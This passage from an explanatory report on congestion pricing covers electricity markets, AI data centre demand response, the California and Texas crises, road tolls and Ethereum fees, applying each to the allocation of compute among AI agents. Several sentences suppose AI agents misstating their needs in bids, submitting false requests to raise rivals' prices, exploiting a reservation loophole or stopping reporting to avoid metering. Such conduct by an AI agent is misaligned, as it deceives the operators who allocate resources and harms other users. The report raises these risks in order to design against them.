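The cheap hours moved demand away from the evening, as the tariff was meant to do. But they reflect costs across the whole system, and the transformer has a separate limit that isn't priced. The same gap exists with AI crawlers, whose software slows down for a crowded link but not for an overloaded database. Bailey and colleagues expect that prices that change every hour would make the local peaks worse, because car charging would be concentrated in fewer cheap hours. A price that solved the problem would have to differ between households, which they think customers and regulators would resist.

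Letting the app control the charging avoided the peak without any such price, and drivers overrode the app in only 44 of 5,743 sessions. However, 20 of the 70 cars in this group left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 in the cheap-hours group. Nine of the 20 left after a software fault locked the app out of their accounts, but Bailey and colleagues cannot rule out that some owners disliked the arrangement.

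A simpler remedy is to have each car wait a random time before charging. Suppose that ten cars on one transformer each need three hours at 7 kW. If they all start at 10 p.m., they draw 70 kW. If each picks a random start between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., an average of six cars charge at once in the busiest hours and draw 42 kW, though on some nights the peak will be higher. A controller that can pause the cars can hold them to four at a time, or 28 kW, and still finish by 6 a.m. Random delays need no communication between the cars, but they only make an overload less likely. The controller can prevent one if all the charging can fit within the transformer's limit in the time available.

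The Olympic Peninsula project also used randomness to control water heaters that had no temperature reading to base a bid on. When the price rose above its recent average, each heater switched off with a probability that increased with the price. On a middle setting, the probability was 34 percent at one standard deviation above the average and 48 percent at two. A thousand heaters following this rule would reduce their total use gradually as the price rose, even though each one is either on or off. A similar rule could help with AI agents that run on the same model and therefore tend to act at the same moment.

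### Prices that chase demand

Synchronised responses can also have causes other than clocks. Roozbehani and colleagues study a grid that passes its changing wholesale price straight to consumers. The operator in their model doesn't know how consumers will react. It assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of producing the final unit needed to meet that demand.

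Suppose a 1 percent rise in price leads consumers to use 1.5 percent less and producers to supply 1 percent more. If the price starts 10 percent too high, consumers use 15 percent too little. The operator plans for that lower demand and sets a price about 15 percent too low. Consumers then use 22.5 percent too much, and the swings keep growing. If consumers cut their use by only 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise, the price error would halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if demand responds less than supply, in percentage terms, at every price.

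This is the overshoot that a large step size causes in the price update rule, but here the step size depends on the producers' costs rather than the operator's choice. When plants are close to full output, even a large price rise adds little supply, so demand can easily become more responsive to price than supply just as the grid nears its limits.

The paper also simulates a day of five-minute prices. In one market, where demand that did not respond to price had fallen to 7.5 percent of its original level, volatility was 51 times as high as it would have been without real-time pricing. In another, with different production costs and 70 percent of the unresponsive demand remaining, volatility was 2.3 times as high. Forecasting demand from several past periods instead of one could stabilize an unstable market only if the price was already near the right level.

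The model leaves out transmission limits and lets consumers adjust instantly, whereas a limit on how quickly they could change their use would make the market less volatile. Real-time pricing also carries little risk while only a small share of customers face it. The Olympic Peninsula market avoided much of the problem by having devices submit bids before the computer set the price, so the computer could work out how much they would use at any price. A market for AI agents could likewise collect bids for the next interval before setting a price, but this would add a short delay and require some disclosure of what each task is worth.

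### AI data centres that use less power on request

Much of the work that AI chips do can wait, so data centres' electricity demand is less fixed than is usually assumed. In May 2025, a group that included the software company Emerald AI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and a local utility tested this on 256 GPUs in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cluster reduced its power use by 25 percent for three hours on two days, during peak demand on the utilities' grids.

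The software first sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Jobs in the strictest class could not slow down at all. The other three classes could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their normal speed over three to six hours. To save power, the software could lower a chip's power limit, pause a job or give it fewer chips. It chose among these using a model of how each job's speed depended on its power, based on measurements from before the test.

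The cluster made both cuts in response to an instruction rather than a price. Two Arizona utilities specified the size and length of the reduction, required the cluster to reach it gradually over 15 minutes, and barred power use from jumping above its earlier level afterwards. The team also re-enacted an August 2020 emergency in which California's grid operator had to call for sudden reductions. The cluster cut its use by 15 percent and then by a further 10 percent. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, it met every power target and kept every job within its permitted slowdown.

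The test used a small cluster, which draws roughly 100 kW at about 400 watts per chip, while the data centres that worry grid planners draw hundreds of megawatts. The team chose the jobs and their classes with advice from industry, so no paying customer had to decide how much delay to accept. Jobs that answer users in real time kept their full speed. Many of the paper's authors also work for Emerald AI, which makes the software. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), a follow-up by researchers at Emerald AI, NVIDIA, Oracle and two power industry organisations, reports both rapid and sustained cuts, again without slowing priority jobs unacceptably, but its 130 kW cluster is still far smaller than a full data centre.

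These schemes use financial incentives to persuade people to be flexible, then rely on instructions when capacity runs short. Colangelo and colleagues suggest that utilities could offer flexible data centres lower tariffs and faster connection to the grid, and that data centres could offer cheaper computing to users who accept delays. Similarly, the Alberta drivers earned a reward for each kWh they charged at home as long as they let the app decide when. Combining incentives with instructions suits a limit that users must not exceed, for the reasons Weitzman gave, and nobody has to predict how users will react to a price.

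### What a grid operator can rely on

All of these schemes depend on metering. A utility has a meter at each building, and the Phoenix software could read the power use of every chip. But an AI agent may buy computing from one company, data from another and searches from a third, and it may pass part of its task to other agents. Each seller can measure only its own sales, so no seller can calculate the agent's total use. The Olympic Peninsula market left out homes whose meters stopped reporting. If a market for AI agents left out agents that stopped reporting, it would reward them for doing so.

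The limits on a grid are physical and mostly known in advance. Engineers can calculate how much current a line can carry before it overheats, and manufacturers rate each transformer for a certain load. Short overloads are often tolerable. A transformer can briefly carry up to twice its rating, though frequent overloads wear it out. A cluster of processors has similarly clear limits. The capacity of a shared database or website is harder to state because it depends on what the agents request.

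The bidding software was also trustworthy, because the laboratory wrote the formula that the thermostats used and owners could change only the settings. An AI agent that writes its own bids, however, could learn to misstate its needs.

Finally, a grid operator can disconnect customers who have done nothing wrong and are willing to pay. In California in 2000–01 and in Texas in 2021, grid operators ordered blackouts after extreme prices failed to balance supply and demand. An operator of AI agents can similarly disconnect agents on its own servers, but it may not be able to disconnect agents that run elsewhere.

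## California in 2000–01 and Texas in 2021: electricity markets that failed

Extreme prices failed to prevent blackouts in California and Texas for different reasons. In California, most customers never faced the high prices, and some sellers could push prices higher. In Texas, many power plants had frozen and could not have run at any price.

### California's market rules

California opened a new wholesale electricity market in April 1998. The Power Exchange auctioned electricity for each hour of the following day. The California Independent System Operator (ISO) ran the grid and a small real-time market for last-minute gaps between supply and demand. The state's three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five out-of-state companies. They then had to buy their customers' power in these short-term markets instead of signing long-term contracts.

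Retail prices in California did not follow wholesale prices. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, explain that the state had fixed the retail price of energy at about $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 1996, when it expected wholesale prices of about $30. The utilities were to use the difference to pay off old investments such as nuclear plants. Few customers had meters that recorded hourly use, so most could not have responded to hourly prices even if the retail price had not been fixed.

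### Why the price rose

In 2000, a drought reduced the hydropower that California normally imported from the Pacific Northwest. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) found that average imports in late summer fell from 6,764 megawatts (MW) in 1999 to 3,627 MW in 2000. Total demand rose only 6 percent, but the demand left for California's own gas- and oil-fired plants rose 76 percent.

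The average price on the Power Exchange rose from $32 per megawatt-hour in August 1999 to $166 in August 2000. A utility that bought power at $166 and resold it at about $60 lost more than $100 on every megawatt-hour, while its customers had no reason to use less.

Natural gas also became more expensive, as did the permits that plants around Los Angeles needed to emit nitrogen oxides. To separate these costs from the effects of market power, Borenstein and colleagues estimated what each plant cost to run, including fuel and permits, then calculated what the price would have been if every seller had been a price-taker. All sellers receive the same price, set by the most expensive plant needed, so cheaper plants earn a profit even in a competitive market. The table shows the breakdown of wholesale spending from June to October.

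| | 1999 ($ million) | 2000 ($ million) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the power efficiently | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Profits that a competitive market would also have paid | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Extra spending attributed to market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |
| Total | 2,041 | 8,977 | |

The estimate of $4.4 billion for 2000 has a standard error of $430 million. It includes any failure to reach the competitive price, so confusion and poor market design may account for part of it. Only about $350 million came from running more expensive plants than necessary. The rest moved from buyers to sellers, because demand was almost unable to respond to the high price.

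The table does not separate gas costs from permit costs. Joskow and Kahn simulated competitive prices with and without permit costs. They found that permit costs mattered a good deal by the end of the summer, but a large gap between actual and simulated prices remained in most of the period. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities buying power at these prices, commissioned their research.

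Prices must sometimes exceed running costs or nobody would recover the cost of building a plant, as the Cato Institute has objected, but construction costs are too small to explain these prices. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), gas prices in the summer of 2000 would have supported an electricity price of about $75. Recovering the cost of a new plant would have added less than $20, yet prices often exceeded $500. Borenstein and colleagues also found almost no margin above running costs in the two preceding winters, when supply was plentiful, which suggests that they had not left out a large cost.

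The drought gave sellers more opportunities to use their market power. Borenstein and colleagues found that sellers' margins at a given level of demand on their plants were much the same in 2000 as in the two previous years. But the shortage of imports created many more hours in which the operator needed a particular seller's plants. FERC's staff likewise concluded that short supply and flawed market design were the root causes and made manipulation possible.

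### How sellers and buyers moved the price

Suppose a company owns 2,000 MW of plants that cost $50 per MWh to run. With all of them running, the market price is $60 and the company earns 2,000 × $10 = $20,000 an hour. If it shuts down 200 MW, the operator has to call on a plant that charges $100, and every generator is paid that price. The company then earns 1,800 × $50 = $90,000 an hour without colluding with anyone.

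A company that has already sold 1,800 MW at a fixed price has no such incentive. The market price affects only its last 200 MW, and shutting those down loses the $2,000 they would have earned. Joskow and Kahn found that plants across the state produced much less than they profitably could have at market prices. The one supplier that showed no significant signs of withholding had sold most of its output in advance. FERC's staff found that Duke, which had sold much of its output in advance, bid closer to its costs that summer than the other four large plant owners did.

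A company can also withhold power by asking a price that it expects nobody to accept. The ISO limited the price it would pay to $750 at first, then $500 from 1 July and $250 from 7 August. Several companies lowered their bids as the limit fell, offering some plants at or near $750 in May and June and the same plants at $250 or less in September, although gas had become about 60 percent more expensive. The companies replied that no rule required them to bid at cost, and that high bids reflected the risk of breakdowns and limits on how many hours a plant could run. FERC's staff rejected this defense because those risks and limits had not eased over the summer. They did accept that scarcity justified some premium, and recommended investigating only bids above $250. In a separate case, Reliant agreed to pay $13.8 million for holding back about 1,000 MW over two days in June.

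Buyers also acted strategically. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which served about 85 percent of demand in northern California, expected to need 9,060 MW at midday on 26 August. It offered to buy all of this in the day-ahead auction only if the price was $75 or less. The price was $249, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW and left the rest for the ISO's real-time market, where the price limit protected it. This lowered the day-ahead price of the power it did buy. But its customers still needed the rest, so the ISO had to find much more power at the last minute than the real-time market was designed to handle, which was less than 5 percent of demand.

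The price limits had other side effects. They did not apply to power exported to neighbouring states, and exports from May to October were about three times as high as in the same months of either of the two previous years. When the ISO ran short, it bought emergency power at prices above its own limit. Some traders therefore bought power in California, sent it out of the state on paper and sold it back to the ISO as an import.

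### Payments for imaginary congestion relief

The ISO charged companies to use crowded lines and paid companies that relieved the congestion. Its software used the schedules companies submitted, and some traders found they could profit by submitting schedules they never intended to carry out.

In May 1999, the energy trading company Enron scheduled 2,900 MW over a line with only 15 MW available, which triggered the ISO's procedures for relieving congestion. The Power Exchange investigated, and Enron paid a settlement. Later versions were harder to detect. In one, which Enron called "Death Star", a trader collected a payment for scheduling power against the flow on a crowded line, then scheduled the same power back to its starting point over lines outside the ISO's network. No power flowed, and the line stayed as crowded as before. At $30 per megawatt, a 100 MW schedule earned $3,000 an hour,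 less the cost of using the other lines.

Enron also tried to create congestion on a major line between northern and southern California, where it had paid $3.6 million for rights to the congestion revenue on 1,000 MW. It collected about $33 million from those rights in July and August 2000. To raise the congestion price, it exaggerated its customers' demand in the south and understated it in the north. FERC's staff concluded that these false schedules generally failed to move the price. Enron profited largely because PG&E and Southern California Edison, whose bids usually set the price, were understating their own demand on a much larger scale.

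Other companies besides Enron also used this kind of scheduling, and the ISO identified Powerex, Coral and Sempra as the largest recipients of revenue from it. Two Enron traders later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. FERC's staff found no evidence that the schemes caused blackouts, because false schedules change payments without changing the physical flow of power.

### Blackouts and reform in California

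Before resorting to involuntary cutoffs, a utility could call on customers who had accepted interruptions in return for a lower rate. Borenstein and colleagues count 20 such calls from January to October 2000, compared with one in all of 1999. This was not enough the following winter, when gas prices rose much further, imports from the Northwest almost disappeared, and many plants were out of service. The utilities had also lost so much money that some suppliers doubted they would be paid. The ISO ordered blackouts, which it attributed to the limited supply on offer and too little transmission capacity from south to north.

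The Power Exchange closed in January 2001, and a state agency took over most of the buying. PG&E went bankrupt. The frozen retail price had only delayed the cost, much of which eventually fell on customers and taxpayers.

In December 2000, FERC ended the rule confining the utilities to the short-term markets, allowing them to use long-term contracts. In June 2001, it imposed price limits across the western states and required sellers there to offer their available power. Because the limits covered the whole region, sellers could no longer gain by exporting power to escape California's own limit. Joskow and Kahn date the end of the extreme prices to about the same time, but gas prices in the Pacific Northwest had fallen by more than 60 percent since January, so the timing is weak evidence that the price limits worked. The case for long-term contracts is stronger, because Duke's behaviour during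 the crisis showed how they change a seller's incentives.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid with few connections to the rest of the country. Texas allowed its wholesale price to reach $9,000 per MWh, partly so that the chance of high earnings during shortages would encourage companies to build plants and keep them ready.

The winter storm in mid-February raised demand for heating while freezing power plants, gas wells and pipelines. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by federal regulators (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation, nearly half of the grid's highest winter demand, was out of service for over two days. According to Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators,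 gas facilities*, the report also found that 81 percent of freeze-related outages in Texas and the neighbouring states the storm affected happened at temperatures within the plants' stated design limits, and that more than 20 Texas plants had no plans for cold weather.

ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of blackouts to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

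During the blackouts, the market price fell below the $9,000 limit. Disconnected customers no longer count as demand, so a blackout can reduce scarcity as a pricing formula measures it. The Texas Tribune (2023) reports that the state's Public Utility Commission believed the pricing system was malfunctioning and ordered the price to the maximum on 15 and 16 February. The commission hoped to increase generation and persuade large industrial users to cut back. Trying to reduce industrial use was reasonable, but a higher price could do little for supply, because any plant able to run would already have made a large profit at $1,000 and raising the price could not thaw frozen gas wells.

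The price stayed at $9,000 for more than 80 hours. Ava Community Energy's *Impact of ERCOT February Extreme Weather Event* (2021) puts that week's power sales at $50 billion, compared with $1 billion for all of February 2020.

### The dispute over the Texas price

The case for an emergency price became much weaker once widespread outages ended late on 17 February, but ERCOT kept the price at the maximum for more than another day. In *Texas grid operator made $16 billion price error during winter storm*, Singh (2021) reported that the market's independent monitor had concluded that this was an error that led to $16 billion in overcharges, and had recommended reversing them. London Economics International, a consultancy, calculated that under the normal pricing rules the average price would have dropped below $1,000 by 18 February.

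The Public Utility Commission let the charges stand, and the power company Luminant challenged its orders in court. Luminant reported losing more than a billion dollars in the storm. A generator can lose money when prices are high if it has promised more power than its plants can produce, because it has to buy the rest. In March 2023, an appeals court ruled that the commission had exceeded its authority by replacing competition with a fixed price. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the ruling 7–0 in June 2024. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court held that market pricing must sometimes give way to keeping the grid reliable, and that the commission may decide when. The commission could have recalculated the charges but was not required to.

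Customers with fixed retail rates avoided the immediate price, but others did not. According to *Beyond Texas*, by NRG, a company that sells electricity to households, passing the maximum price straight through would have raised the energy part of a typical household's February bill from $0.74 to $308.44 a day. Fox 4's *Texas Supreme Court sides with state regulators hiking prices* mentions a business in the town of Allen that received an $82,000 bill. A household paying the wholesale price had a strong reason to use less, but exposing people to a price is useful only if they can respond to it, and turning off the heating in a severe freeze is dangerous.

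The Dallas Express reports that the high prices bankrupted several utility companies and that every member of the commission resigned or was dismissed. Texas has since lowered the maximum price to $5,000. A lower limit makes the next shortage cheaper for buyers but reduces the reward for keeping a plant ready. The joint federal report recommended stronger rules on preparing plants for cold weather, which directly address the cause of the outages.

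### Which failures could recur among AI agents

A flat monthly fee for an AI service closely resembles California's frozen retail price. A user's agent has no reason to do less when processors are scarce, and the company that sells the subscription pays for the extra use. Like California's utilities, the company could face costs that rise by the hour while its income stays fixed. Charging by use would give agents a reason to economise, but the Texas bills show the danger of unlimited charges. A user could set a spending limit, and the agent would pause on reaching it.

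The falling price during the Texas blackouts shows a flaw that any price update rule could have. In the example with two agents and a capacity of 4 units, the agents ask for 7 units at a price of 1. If a hard cap holds their use to 4, a rule based on metered use leaves the price at 1, because metered use doesn't exceed capacity. The operator also needs to count the refused requests. But if requests are free, an agent could submit false ones to raise the price for its competitors, much as Enron submitted false schedules. A small deposit on each request would discourage this. The operator would return the deposit if the agent used what it asked for or if the operator refused the request.

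Paying agents to give up reservations would be especially risky, because an agent could reserve processors it does not need and then collect a payment for releasing them. Software that tries many sequences of requests and repeats the profitable ones could find this loophole without anyone intending fraud. It would be safer to pay only for metered reductions in use, compared with earlier use that the agent could not easily inflate.

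Withholding could recur wherever a few companies own most of the processors, or where agents can buy computing time and resell it. Selling most capacity in advance at fixed prices would help, for the same reason it did with Duke. Agents would still have a reason to use less if they could resell reserved time they did not need.

Computing supply can also fail to respond when prices rise. A data centre cannot install thousands of new chips within an hour, and one power failure or software fault can disable many machines at once. A higher price can then only reduce demand, so the operator needs spare capacity or a plan for which work to stop first.

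Electricity is unusual in how little time the operator has before an imbalance can bring down the whole grid. In an emergency, operators usually cut off whole neighbourhoods regardless of how urgently each customer needs power. A computing cluster, by contrast, can queue most jobs and refuse particular agents while the rest continue.

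## Road tolls

An overcrowded road slows down instead of failing, so one more driver can always join it and delay the others. A toll can make drivers take that delay into account, and the operator does not need to know why anyone is travelling.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou illustrated the problem in 1920 with a choice between two roads. In a common version, 1,000 drivers are going to the same place. The wide road always takes 1 minute, and the narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it. Each trip then takes 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 minutes.

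If only x drivers took the narrow road, the total would be

x × (x/1000) + (1,000 − x) × 1 minutes.

This is lowest at x = 500, where it comes to 250 + 500 = 750 minutes.

Drivers don't reach this split on their own because each one ignores the delay they cause others. A driver who joins x others on the narrow road delays each of them by 1/1000 of a minute, or x/1000 minutes in total. At x = 500, that is half a minute. Suppose the operator charges a toll on the narrow road that drivers consider as bad as half a minute's delay. Drivers then treat the narrow road as if it took x/1000 + 0.5 minutes, which equals the wide road's 1 minute when 500 drivers use the narrow road.

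The drivers are no better off at first. Those on the narrow road save half a minute and pay a toll worth half a minute. The whole gain of 250 minutes goes to the toll operator, so drivers benefit only if the operator returns the money or spends it on something they value.

### Stockholm's charge

Stockholm tested a road charge from January 2006 until that summer. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, whenever they crossed a boundary around the inner city in either direction between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. After a referendum, the city brought the charge back permanently in August 2007.

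Stockholm's planners aimed to reduce traffic across the zone boundary by 10 to 15 percent. *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) reports an actual reduction of about 22 percent. *Preparing a congestion charging scheme*, from the European urban transport programme CIVITAS, cites an evaluation of 2006 to 2008 that found 18 percent less traffic inside the zone.

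The trial figure compares traffic with its level before the charge, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed, such as the extra buses the city added for the trial. Such comparisons become less reliable over longer periods, so Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, adjusted for outside influences on traffic. They found that the charge's effect had grown slightly by 2011. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018) also reports that Stockholm's drivers became more sensitive to price over time. In Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013, drivers became less sensitive. An operator that measures the price response once therefore can't assume it will stay the same.

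Most Stockholm residents opposed the congestion charge before the trial, but a small majority supported it by the end, according to *Lessons from the Stockholm congestion charging trial* (Eliasson, 2008).

### New York's charge

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. Most cars pay $9 a day if they enter between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends, and $2.25 at other times. Trucks pay more, and two highways along the edges of the zone are free. The car toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

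Before the toll began, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and receives the revenue, had no continuous count of vehicles entering the zone. It estimated a baseline for each month from traffic on bridges and tunnels and from counts made on one Wednesday in October 2022 and one in October 2023. Those counts showed about 640,000 entries a day, including vehicles that used only the free highways. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) found that entries from January to October 2025 were about 11 percent below the baseline. The MTA's press release *ICYMI* (2026) reports the same percentage drop for the full first year, or 27 million fewer vehicles.

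The counts since the toll began are more reliable, because they all come from the same cameras. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of these official counts, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Traffic has therefore not risen again, but this comparison cannot show how much of the further decline the toll caused.

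Speeds improved less inside the zone than on the way into it. The MTA found that during peak toll hours from January to October 2025, average speeds in the zone and on the free highways were 4.6 percent higher than a year earlier. On the bridges and tunnels leading into the zone, morning speeds rose by an average of 23 percent. In the Holland Tunnel, they rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles per hour.

In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, using Google Maps data on Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. They weighted these cities so that their combined traffic matched New York's before the toll, a method called a synthetic control, and measured the toll's effect as the gap that opened afterwards. A comparison with the previous year assumes that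 speeds would otherwise have stayed the same, but traffic in most cities was faster in January and February 2025 than in the preceding months. Speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, or 18 percent, of which Cook and colleagues attributed 15 percentage points to the toll. Their revised paper, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, lowers the estimate to 11 percent.

Cook and colleagues also found that speeds rose outside the zone, especially on roads that many drivers had used to reach it, so drivers on those roads got a faster trip without paying. Removing a few cars can raise speeds a great deal on one road and hardly at all on another, because speed does not fall steadily as a road fills up. The number of cars fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but the early version of the study found that the increase in speed was over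 5 miles per hour larger on the bridge.

The toll can affect traffic outside the zone, which makes it hard to find a fair comparison within the city. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) compares traffic inside the zone with traffic elsewhere in Manhattan and estimates a 40 percent fall, but notes that the true figure may be closer to 20 percent. It also finds that some drivers moved to untolled crossings, which would inflate the estimate by adding traffic to the places used for comparison. But *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026), which studies traffic and ambulances around the 60th Street boundary, finds little sign that traffic moved to adjacent areas. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) uses a forecast of what travel would have been without the toll instead of comparison areas.

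Traffic can slow even when fewer vehicles enter, because speed also depends on how far each vehicle drives once inside and how much road space construction and double-parked trucks take up. SparkyData notes that entries to this part of Manhattan have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet yellow taxis became slower through the 2010s. In 2026, the city's measure of yellow-taxi speed fell to 6.5 miles per hour, its lowest level on record. Cook and colleagues' estimate can still be right, since the streets might have been even slower without the toll.

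### Tolls that change with traffic

A fixed toll cannot respond to a sudden rush. Minnesota's toll lanes on two highways near Minneapolis use something closer to the price update rule. Buses and cars with passengers travel free, and solo drivers can pay to join them. Every three minutes, a computer adjusts the toll based on the number of vehicles per mile in the toll lane. The toll ranges from 25 cents when the lane is nearly empty to $8 when it is crowded, and is meant to discourage solo drivers from entering before the lane slows down.

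Janson and Levinson (2014) tested this assumption in *HOT or Not* by using two years of records to compare each change in the toll with the change in traffic over the next three minutes. Where the results were statistically significant, use of the lane typically rose by about 3 to 8 percent after a 10 percent increase in the toll.

They suggest that drivers treat the toll as information. The signs at the entrances showed the price but not the travel time, so a high toll was one of the few clues that the road ahead was congested and the toll lane would save time. Drivers may also have overestimated the benefit, since they saved under three minutes on average and paid the equivalent of $60 to $124 per hour saved. If they knew the lane would save exactly two minutes, a higher toll should still deter some of them.

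This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because traffic also determines the toll. As rush hour builds, more cars enter the lane, the toll rises, and three minutes later still more cars arrive that might have come whatever the toll was.

Janson and Levinson tried to separate the two effects by changing the pricing formula without telling drivers. In the clearest of three experiments, which lasted five weeks, the average toll was 39 percent higher than in the same weeks a year earlier, and the lane was 8 percent more crowded. In the weeks just before the experiment, both had been slightly lower than a year earlier. But the researchers had expected the new formula to raise the toll by only about 15 percent, and much of the remaining increase probably came from heavier traffic, so the experiment didn't fully separate the two effects. The other two experiments gave both positive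 and negative estimates.

If high tolls do attract drivers, the rule can make congestion worse. A crowded lane raises the toll, the toll draws in more drivers, and the toll rises again until it reaches the maximum. Displaying travel times beside the toll would mean drivers didn't have to guess from the price. An AI agent choosing between data sources or models it can't inspect could make the same mistake and take a high price as a sign of quality. If the price is high only because the service is busy, the agent will add to the queue. The operator could reduce this risk by publishing the current waiting time and separate information on quality.

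### Self-driving cars that avoid the charge

A toll changes behaviour only through the actions it charges for. New York charges private cars for entering the zone, not for the time they spend there. Taxis and ride-hailing cars can instead pay 75 cents or $1.50 per trip, which they collect from the passenger, so an empty taxi can look for its next customer without paying. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this low charge makes the scheme relatively ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. In SparkyData's comparison of 2026 with 2025, weekday entries by private cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2 percent.

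Self-driving cars could exploit such gaps much more, because they can drive with nobody inside. Suppose a commuter works in the zone for eight hours, parking costs $10 an hour, and circling the block costs $2 an hour in electricity and wear. Parking would cost $80 and circling $16, with the same $9 toll either way. A thousand cars circling like this would add traffic all day, but the official count would show no more entries than if they had parked. The car could also drop off its owner, leave the zone and return in the evening for no extra toll. Stockholm's rule would charge for those additional crossings, but not for circling inside the boundary.

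A charge of 15 cents per minute of driving in the zone would raise the cost of circling by $72, to $88, so the car would park. A charge per mile would work less well, because the car could reduce its bill by driving on the slowest streets.

Even a correct toll can fail if cars all reroute at once. Suppose all 1,000 cars in Pigou's example drive themselves, use the same software and choose their road from the previous minute's traffic. The toll is the correct half minute. If 400 cars used the narrow road in the last minute, its travel time plus toll appears to be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 minutes. This is less than the wide road's 1 minute, so all 1,000 cars take the narrow road. A minute later, its total appears to be 1.5 minutes, so they all take the wide road. The narrow road still averages 500 cars a minute, but the cars spend 1,000 minutes in total every time, as if there were no toll. Human drivers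 are less likely to move together, because they have different habits and information.

The software could avoid this synchronised response by choosing each car's road at random with equal odds. The narrow road would then usually get between 470 and 530 cars, and the total time would average about 750 minutes. The toll is still necessary, because without it each owner would gain by setting their car to always take the narrow road. Researchers have also had language-model agents choose between two roads, but they let the agents message each other instead of charging a toll.

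### Average traffic and the limit at any moment

New York's toll reduced traffic without anyone judging which trips were important. Some drivers moved their trips to just before 5 a.m., when the higher toll begins. The hour before 5 a.m. was the only weekday hour in which the MTA found more entries than before the toll was introduced. This shift resembles the midnight surge in electric-car charging, but it does less harm because the streets have room at that hour.

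The toll does not hold entries at a set number, because the zone admits every driver who is willing to pay, however many others are already inside. Average daily entries rose from about 534,000 in January 2025 to 580,000 in May under the same toll schedule, and Sunday entries rose 17 percent between January and October.

Pigou's example has the same weakness. If roadworks lengthen the trip on the wide road to 1.2 minutes, the old toll lets 700 cars onto the narrow road, but the best number is now 600. To get there, the operator would have to raise the toll to the equivalent of 0.6 minutes. Doing this in time requires knowing about the roadworks and how drivers will respond. Stockholm's planners misjudged drivers' response even with months to prepare.

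By Weitzman's reasoning, a price can still suit a road, because the penalty for setting it too low is usually only a slower trip.

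## Transaction fees on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers that runs programs for anyone who pays, and it recalculates its price about every 12 seconds. Many of its customers are programs, such as trading bots that control their own funds and choose what to pay without human approval. These bots are more like AI agents facing a price than drivers or households are.

Ethereum maintains a blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers store and check. It adds transactions in batches called blocks. Gas measures the work a transaction causes, from 21,000 units for a simple payment to millions for a complicated program. Each computer repeats this work, so a block must be small enough for a modest machine to process in time.

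### The base fee

Until 2021, users bid for space in each block and paid what they bid. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, explains that this made bidding difficult, because the best bid depended on what everyone else was offering at that moment. In August 2021, Ethereum adopted a proposal called EIP-1559, under which every transaction in a block pays the same base fee per unit of gas. The previous block determines this fee:

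next base fee = base fee × (1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target)/target).

This is the price update rule with each change expressed as a percentage of the current price. The target is half of what a block can hold, so a full block uses twice the target and raises the fee by 12.5 percent, while an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. The usual unit is the gwei, a billionth of Ethereum's currency, ether. Ten full blocks in a row raise a fee of 20 gwei to 20 × 1.125¹⁰, or about 65 gwei, in two minutes.

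*More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu, Leonardos et al., 2026) gives the current limit as 60 million gas per block and the target as 30 million. The limit is a hard cap, because the other computers on the network reject a larger block however much its transactions would pay. The base fee steers average use toward the target. Average use matters for burdens that build up over time, such as the data that the computers have to store.

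The gap between target and limit leaves room for bursts and makes some excess demand visible. If every block were full, Roughgarden points out, the record would not show whether the fee was too low or exactly right. Likewise, under the hard cap in the two-agent example, there was no record of the demand that was refused. On Ethereum, blocks above the target reveal excess demand, but only up to the limit, so the fee rises by 12.5 percent whether users want enough space to fill one block or five.

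Each user sets a maximum price and a tip per unit of gas, and pays the base fee plus the tip, up to that maximum. If the base fee is 100 gwei, a user with a maximum of 200 and a tip of 4 pays 104, while a user with a maximum of 105 and a tip of 10 pays 105. If the base fee rises above a user's maximum, the transaction waits, so nobody receives an unexpected bill like those in Texas.

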